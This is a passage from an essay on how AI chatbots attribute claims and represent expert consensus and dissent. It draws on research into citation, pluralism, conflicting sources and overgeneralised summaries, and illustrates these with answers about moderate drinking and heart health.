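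It also attributed a claim about Musk's motives to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article that only subscribers could read. A reader trying to find out who had made the claim would have had to find the Wikipedia page and then subscribe to *Le Monde*.

A false attribution does more damage than a missing citation because it gives the reader a false reason to trust the claim. If a chatbot writes that light drinking is harmless, the reader can consider how often the chatbot is right about such things. If it falsely adds that a well-known cardiologist holds this view, the reader may believe it on the word of someone who neither said it nor authorised anyone to say it for her.

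The same objection applies to a product that imitates experts on purpose. Suppose a writing tool comments on a health article in the name of a real cardiologist who has never seen it. The comments might be good and might resemble what she would have written, but she has not judged this article and will not answer for the advice if it is wrong. A small notice that the comments are only "inspired by" her work would correct the false impression for readers who saw it, but she still would not have consented.

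People can also lose others' trust when statements are falsely attributed to them. In research that the BBC published alongside the study, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Altered quotations are at least easy to catch when the system has the source page, because ordinary software can compare the quotation with the page word for word before the reader sees the answer.

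### Whether readers look at the sources

Disclosure helps a reader check an answer only if she looks at what the model discloses. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) discusses a survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. This figure is self-reported, so the true share may be lower.

Even readers who click a link may not discover a problem. Suppose that one of an answer's four links does not support its sentence, and that one reader in four opens a single link at random. About 6 per cent of readers will open that link. Most of the others will see four links and no sign of a problem.

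The names on the links may still affect people who never open them. The title of another article by Reeves, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), sums up a survey of this effect. It is sensible to trust an answer more because it cites a good newspaper if the newspaper supports the answer. If the link is irrelevant, the newspaper's reputation is no reason to trust the answer, but a reader who does not click cannot tell that the link is irrelevant.

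Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that users should match their trust in a model to how trustworthy it is. They say this is difficult because users cannot see the model's data or methods, and because the conversation flows so smoothly that users may not stop to think about either. More links to sources would address the first difficulty but might do little about the second. A system could do some of the checking itself by testing each link before showing it and marking unsupported sentences. The reader would then benefit without clicking, but she would be relying on the system's check.

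### What each view of the testifier requires

If the source authors testify individually, readers need to know who they are and what they wrote. A system that retrieves pages can provide this information, but a model that answers from its weights cannot, because many texts influence its answer and the methods for estimating that influence often pick out texts that do not contain the fact. A list of authors would also need to show which of them had copied from one another.

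If the source authors testify as a group, readers need to know who belongs to the group and how it reaches its view. The model's developer would need to disclose the sources in the training data, the share of each, and the rules for filtering and repeating texts. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists kinds of sources but gives no shares. This information would describe the whole model, so a company could publish it once instead of attaching it to every answer.

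If the answer is the company's statement, the company's instructions to the model matter most. A reader should be able to see which company trained the model, which one deployed it, what each told it to do about alcohol, and whether either takes responsibility for the answer. The retrieved pages would then be the company's evidence, as a newspaper's sources are its evidence for a story.

If the model itself testifies, or nobody does, the reader mainly needs to know which version of the model she is using and how often it has been right on similar questions. Retrieved pages still help because they let her check the claim without trusting the model. But she could believe a well-tested model's answer without knowing which authors it learned from, just as she can rely on a thermometer without knowing who made it.

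Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose a system that would cover several of these needs. Each AI agent would carry an unforgeable credential with details such as its owner, model version and main training data. When one agent asked another for information, both would log the exchange in a standard form. The reply would carry a signature and a summary of its sources, including how much weight each had received. On request, an agent would also explain what evidence would overturn its conclusion. Readers might see different visual markers on claims from peer-reviewed consensus and claims from a collection of blogs.

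Signed records of this kind could expose some false agreement. If a chatbot's mistake about heart attacks spread to four websites, and each site kept the record of where its text came from, a second chatbot could detect that the four pages had a single origin. However, the proposal depends on the sites' operators cooperating, and an operator who wanted a site to look independent could retype the claim without the record.

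A signature also proves only who produced a text and that nobody has changed it since, so a wine merchant can still sign a false claim. The summary of weights raises a further problem because it is the agent's own account of how it reached its answer. If the sources are retrieved pages, a developer could test that account by removing each page in turn and asking the question again. Weights for training texts would be much harder to verify because influence estimates are still unreliable.

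Tracking authorship could also harm the authors. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. A nurse who writes anonymously about drinking among her colleagues may be a valuable source because nobody can trace the post to her. A system that had to name every author would have to expose her or omit her post.

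## How a model should report consensus and dissent

A chatbot could cite every page behind its answer about alcohol and still leave the reader unsure how far those pages agree. It might write that "experts believe light drinking does not protect the heart". That could mean that all cardiologists think so, that most do, or that a heart association has adopted the claim as its official position. A reader who picks the wrong meaning will form a false belief, even if the sentence was true as the chatbot's sources meant it.

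### What "experts believe" can mean

In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, Pettigrew (2022) builds on List's three kinds of collective attitude and argues that statements about what a group believes have many more meanings than speakers notice. For one thing, it can be unclear who belongs to the group. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is about Russians in general, but a sentence about what Russia believed at the start of its 1917 peace talks with Germany is about a few diplomats. "Experts" can likewise mean everyone with a medical degree or the much smaller number of people who study alcohol and heart disease.

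What share of members must agree is also unclear, and Pettigrew thinks it depends on what the listener will do with the information. Suppose a nurse is 70 per cent confident that a patient is well enough for an operation. It would be fine to tell a curious friend that the nurse believes this, but wrong to tell the surgeon. If 70 per cent of a climate panel accept a forecast, "the panel believes it" may be good enough for a historian but not for a policymaker. A chatbot may give the same sentence about alcohol to a student writing an essay and to a man who has just had a heart attack, even though the man may need wider agreement behind it.

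The phrase seems fair if the remaining 30 per cent have no opinion, but much less fair if they think the claim is false. Pettigrew suggests that the relevant figure may be the percentage who believe the claim minus the percentage who disbelieve it, which in the second case would be 40 percentage points.

People who all accept a claim may still disagree about the reasons for it. Pettigrew imagines scientists who all accept the same theory. Half of them think it is simpler than its rival and value simplicity most. The other half think it is less simple but explains things better, and they value explanation most. It is true that "scientists believe the theory", but the two halves contradict each other on every reason for it. A reader who treated their agreement as strong evidence would overlook that at least half of them must be wrong about why the theory is better.

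An official position can also be ambiguous. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a hiring committee discusses the candidates and agrees on one whom nobody ranked first, because he is the only one whom nobody ranked last. If the committee's official rules had required adding up the rankings, a different candidate would have won. "The committee believes he is the best" would then be true of what the members agreed among themselves but false of the result under their rules.

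Pettigrew objects mainly that these phrases mislead people even when the speaker is honest and well informed. Listeners need background knowledge to work out which meaning is right, and they often lack it. If a newspaper reports that Bangladesh believes a war is just, meaning that the country's senior officials do, readers who know little about Bangladesh may form a false view of its citizens. A phrase such as "the medical community believes" can also suggest an organisation with a procedure for reaching decisions, and so lend authority to anyone who claims to speak for it.

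He compares the problem to one with generic sentences, which describe a whole category without saying how much of it they cover. People accept that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" when they know that about 1 per cent do, but people who hear such a sentence tend to infer that a large proportion do. A speaker who knows the share is small can therefore lead a listener to believe it is large, without lying. "Experts doubt that wine is safe" is also a generic sentence.

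Pettigrew advises dropping such phrases wherever people are likely to misunderstand them and spelling out the intended meaning instead. This takes more words, but he replies that little is lost, because an ambiguous phrase was not conveying the precise meaning anyway. A chatbot has a harder problem, which is that a precise statement needs facts that may not exist. If nobody has surveyed cardiologists about wine, no model can truthfully report what percentage of them doubt its benefits. It can still name the bodies that have reviewed the evidence and report what each concluded.

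### The case for one voice and the case for several

People who have to act often want one clear answer. A summary of the research may not help a man decide whether to give up wine. The 1956 radiation panel left out its disagreements to present a single account. Dissent is also easy to exaggerate. If 95 of 100 researchers accept a claim, and a chatbot gives one paragraph to them and one to the other five, a reader may conclude that the field is evenly split. People with something to sell can exploit this false balance. Wine merchants, for example, would need only a few sceptical papers to keep a question looking open.

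On the other hand, readers cannot weigh a disagreement they don't know about. A woman whose mother had breast cancer and a man whose father died of a heart attack might reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence on alcohol. If a chatbot gives them both the same verdict without mentioning the disagreement, they can't weigh the evidence for themselves.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, think the greatest danger comes from subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone, because these convince experts as well as laypeople. They call such output "careless speech" and fear that it will gradually make shared knowledge poorer and more uniform. They propose a legal duty that would push developers towards answers based on plural and representative sources. Their concern is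 plausible even for fairly good answers, because one model may give the same simplification to millions of people, whereas a newspaper that oversimplifies a dispute has rivals that may report it differently.

Most readers cannot judge a technical dispute, as defenders of a single voice can point out, but they can use simpler facts about it, such as how many researchers dissent, whether the drinks industry pays them, and whether they reject a result or only think it is smaller than others do. An answer can also be clear without omitting dissent if it opens with a recommendation and then identifies who disagrees. Hiding a dispute preserves public trust only among readers who never find out about it.

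The objection about false balance is a good reason not to give every view equal space, but not a reason to leave out the minority. Saying that five researchers in 100 disagree is more accurate than omitting them or giving them half the answer. Marchal and colleagues expect a competent system to recognise when a field has reached a firm consensus despite a loud fringe. It should also be able to explain why a real debate exists, for instance because data are missing or researchers interpret the same data differently.

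### Three designs for an answer

In the simplest design, the model gives one answer with a level of confidence, such as "light drinking probably does not protect the heart (about 70 per cent)". The figure is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims the model labels this way are true. The share of experts who agree is a different figure, and it can be much higher if they all rely on the same flawed studies. A reader given only a confidence level learns how much to rely on the claim but not who disputes it or why.

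In another design, the model gives a response that contains or combines all the reasonable answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas people consider acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

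The "or" in this definition is a problem for questions of fact. If a third of the public believes that red wine prevents heart attacks, the belief counts as reasonable by the second test even if the evidence is firmly against it. Popular support seems relevant to whether a city should ban wine advertising, but not to what wine does to arteries. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance and suggest that a model could state the support or certainty for each answer, though they add that the models of the time struggled to do this.

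The remaining design is distributional pluralism, which gives answers in proportion to opinion in a chosen population. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It suits a patient badly, because if 30 per cent of the population believes in the benefits of wine, about 30 per cent of patients will hear that belief as the answer, with no sign that most people reject it. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that somebody has to choose the population, and that a harmful opinion will appear as often as people hold it. (They describe steerable pluralism as well, in which a user can ask for an answer from a particular perspective, such as that of a temperance society.)

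### Measuring how many views an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea of a range of reasonable answers into a score. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable viewpoints on question *x*, the coverage of model *M*'s response is

$$\text{coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

The term after the sum is 1 if the response represents viewpoint *y* and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the fraction of viewpoints represented. On gun control in the United States, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that represented only supporters of stricter laws and people with one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. These two groups made up about 61 and 5 per cent of participants, so weighting each viewpoint by its popularity would raise the score to about 0.66.

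The researchers identified the viewpoints by having 1,208 people in the United States vote on one another's written opinions, then grouping those who voted alike. The participants also rated how well eight models' responses represented their views. A response covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Over 60 questions, the models' average coverage scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. All eight models' responses together covered only 69 per cent of the viewpoints.

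Seven of the eight models also had a weighted score below 0.524, the score for satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes the threshold for satisfying those groups harder to reach. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions concern values such as free speech and family life, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models report medical disputes.

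One of their comparisons bears on what companies mean by neutrality. For seven models and 15 questions, they compared each model's coverage of viewpoints with other researchers' ratings of its political slant. Models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, but the likely explanation is that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral to everyone while leaving out most people's views.

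A high score is not always good, either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a model can raise its coverage by adding views that have no support. A fair test therefore also has to check whether each view is defensible, and the result then depends on who does the checking and how they settle their disagreements. For alcohol, a panel of cardiologists and a panel of wine writers would produce different lists of reasonable answers.

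Post-training may already push models towards this design. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that trained assistants gave less varied answers than base models partly because each answer was longer and combined what the base model would have spread across several. But a user can easily narrow the range of views by accident. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views after a user revealed a belief. Someone who asks "Isn't a glass of red wine good for my heart?" may therefore hear less about the other side than someone who asks what the evidence shows.

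### What models do when their sources disagree

How a model should respond when its sources differ depends on why they differ. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts sort the search results for 458 questions by how the sources were related. The researchers also set out how a response should handle each case. If the sources only cover different parts of a question, the response should combine them. If some are out of date, it should prefer the newest. If they report opposing opinions or research results, it should describe the debate neutrally. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, responded as the researchers specified.

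| How the sources are related | Ordinary request | Model first names the relation | Researchers supply the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| They complement one another | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Some are outdated or false | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| They report conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Given an ordinary request, the model handled real disputes properly only about a third of the time. It usually failed by giving one view, or by giving several while strongly favouring one. Its success rate doubled when it had to identify the kind of disagreement before answering, so it could describe a debate but often did not. With this extra step, the model did slightly worse when the sources agreed, because it sometimes expressed doubt where there was none. Even the best model correctly identified the relation between the sources only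 65.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the responses, and it agreed with human judges in 89 per cent of a sample.

A neutral summary is appropriate only if both sides deserve a hearing. Cattan and colleagues have a separate category for misinformation, in which a response should ignore the false source, but only five of their 458 questions fell into it. Their results therefore provide little evidence of whether a model can tell a scientific dispute from a merchant's imitation of one.

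Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, examined the individual claims in a response. They check each claim against every source and count it as conflicted if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. They also measure how one-sided the conflict is. If $D^{+}$ is the set of supporting sources and $D^{-}$ the set of contradicting ones, the ratio for a claim is

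$$\frac{|D^{-}|}{|D^{+}| + |D^{-}|}$$

A claim's score is the share of its sources that contradict it, so a claim with six supporting sources and two contradicting ones gets 2/8, or 0.25. The researchers gave three models web pages that disagreed about a subject and asked for a three-paragraph report. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51 per cent of claims were conflicted. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and note disagreements lowered that share only to 50 per cent, and raised Qwen3-32B's from 54 to 56 per cent.

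These figures probably make the reports look worse than they were. A model that follows the instructions may write that one study found a benefit from wine and another found none. The method splits this into two claims, and the sources contradict each, so a balanced sentence counts as two conflicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the results suggestive. The ratio also gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a medical journal.

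Their next experiment is more encouraging. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions using search results, told them which of their claims conflicted, and let them answer again. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent, compared with 86.8 after general advice to attend to the evidence. On the questions where the method detected a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. It made one of those mistakes by following a majority. In a similar test, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

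### Summaries that claim too much

A model can also lose dissent and doubt when it summarises a single source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a finding: turning a statement about a certain number of people into a generic one, moving a result from the past tense into the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, "62 per cent of the participants who drank lightly had lower blood pressure" might become "light drinking lowers blood pressure".

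Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 of the 100 contained one. When they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Claude models broadened findings least, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent, but users of ordinary chatbots usually can't change that setting.

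The researchers also compared models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Odds can sound more dramatic than percentages. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 83 per cent of the models' would have.

Peters and Chin-Yee stress that not every broad conclusion is wrong, since scientists have to generalise to learn anything. They measured only whether a summary went further than its source, and the models they tested are now old. But their results show why a careful set of sources doesn't guarantee a careful answer. Researchers may state exactly whom they studied in a trial and what they could not rule out, and a summary that drops those limits removes the points on which other researchers disagree with them.

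### How readers respond to stated confidence

Readers cannot see the probabilities inside a model, so they judge its confidence from its words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States models' explanations and asked them to estimate how likely the answers were to be correct. Few participants knew enough about the subjects to check the answers. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

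The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that an answer with a low probability began with an expression of doubt. Readers' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The method works only if a model's internal probabilities are a good guide to its accuracy.

Describing dissent takes space, so a careful account of four reviews that disagree may leave a reader more confident than a single sentence would, simply because it is longer. Putting the uncertainty in the opening sentence, as Steyvers and colleagues did, might reduce this effect.

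People who hold a minority view may also object to how a model describes it, and an experiment on political discussion let them do so. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system to write statements for groups whose members disagreed. Members wrote their opinions, the system drafted several statements, and the group ranked them. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it for another ranking. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

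Tessler and colleagues report that the system gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of just following the majority. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, however, its statements did not differ significantly from those of human mediators in how far they included the minority's position. The procedure may matter more than whether a person or a machine writes the statement. By ranking and criticising drafts, the members had a chance to make the statement their own, somewhat as the radiation panel did with its report. Sceptical cardiologists have no such chance when a chatbot tells a reader what they think, because they have not seen the draft.

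### The companies' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for questions people disagree about. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default. When a question has several serious answers, the models should describe the significant views fairly, explain how much support each has, and give it attention in proportion to that support.

In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides and generally keeps quiet about personal opinions on divisive subjects. It wants Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and to be able to argue for a position in terms that its supporters would accept. It also rejects false balance and wants Claude to say when the evidence is clear, even if some people won't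 like the answer.

Under OpenAI's rule, a model gives something like a range of answers weighted by support, while Anthropic's rule depends more on first deciding whether a question is really open. Both leave the model with a difficult judgement. "Support" for a view about alcohol could mean the number of researchers who hold it, the number of official bodies that endorse it, or the strength of the evidence, and these measures can favour different views. Deciding whether the evidence is ambiguous is no easier, since people who disagree about alcohol often disagree about that too.

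### Two answers about alcohol

In December 2024, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published its *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health*. The committee compared moderate drinkers with people who had never drunk, which avoids the old mistake of counting former drinkers as non-drinkers. It concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers had lower death rates from cardiovascular disease and from all causes, but a higher risk of breast cancer. It had only low certainty that they had fewer non-fatal heart attacks.

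A month later, a federal scientific panel released a draft report that sounded quite different. It put the risk of dying because of alcohol at 1 in 1,000 for Americans who have more than seven drinks a week, and at 1 in 100 for those who have more than nine. The federal dietary guidelines of January 2026 advised people to drink less for better health, without giving a daily limit.

Many of these findings don't directly contradict each other. The committee's findings on the heart and the panel's on alcohol-related deaths could both be true if drinking prevents some heart deaths and causes other deaths. The two groups also considered different amounts. The committee counted up to two drinks a day (14 a week) as moderate for men, well above the level at which the panel put the risk at 1 in 100. But the committee's finding on deaths from all causes does conflict with the 2023 analysis of 107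 studies, which found no lower death rate among light drinkers after adjustment. A model would be wrong to present the whole dispute as old science against new, because the committee's review is newer than the 2023 analysis.

Here is a bad answer to the question "Is moderate drinking good for the heart?":

> No. Experts agree that moderate drinking does not protect the heart. Older studies suggested a benefit, but many newer studies have shown that this was a mistake.

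The answer's claim that "experts agree" is false if those experts include the National Academies committee. "Many newer studies" suggests separate investigations that all reached the same result. The answer also presents a finding about deaths from all causes as one about the heart. Yet it is short, clear and confident, and a system could attach a genuine link to every sentence.

A better answer would be:

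> Moderate drinking may be good for the heart, but the evidence is too uncertain to be a good reason to drink. Expert reviews disagree. In 2024, a US National Academies committee concluded with moderate confidence that moderate drinkers were less likely to die of cardiovascular disease than people who had never drunk, and more likely to get breast cancer. A 2023 analysis of 107 studies found that light drinkers did not live longer overall, but it did not look at the heart separately. A federal panel warned in a 2025 draft report that the risk of dying because of alcohol reaches 1 in 1,000 above seven drinks a week. These reviews are not fully independent. Timothy Naimi worked on both the 2023 analysis and the federal draft, and the reviews rely mainly on studies of people who chose how much to drink, so differences in health or income could explain some of the results. A long trial that assigned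 people at random to drink or abstain would be much stronger evidence.

This answer names three groups and what each one measured, instead of reporting what "experts" believe, so a reader can see that only some of the groups' findings conflict. The remark about Naimi is a reason not to count the two works as wholly separate judgements, but it does not suggest that either is wrong. A reader with a family history of breast cancer can also see why her decision might differ from someone else's.

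The answer is about six times as long as the bad one, and many people will read only its opening, so the opening has to contain both the advice and the uncertainty. It is also the only part that no source supplied. The committee vouches for its finding on cardiovascular deaths, and the panel for its estimate of the risk, but neither said that the evidence is "too uncertain to be a good reason to drink". A model made that judgement by weighing their work, and a reader who accepts it is relying on the model's record with such judgements or on a company willing to vouch for them.
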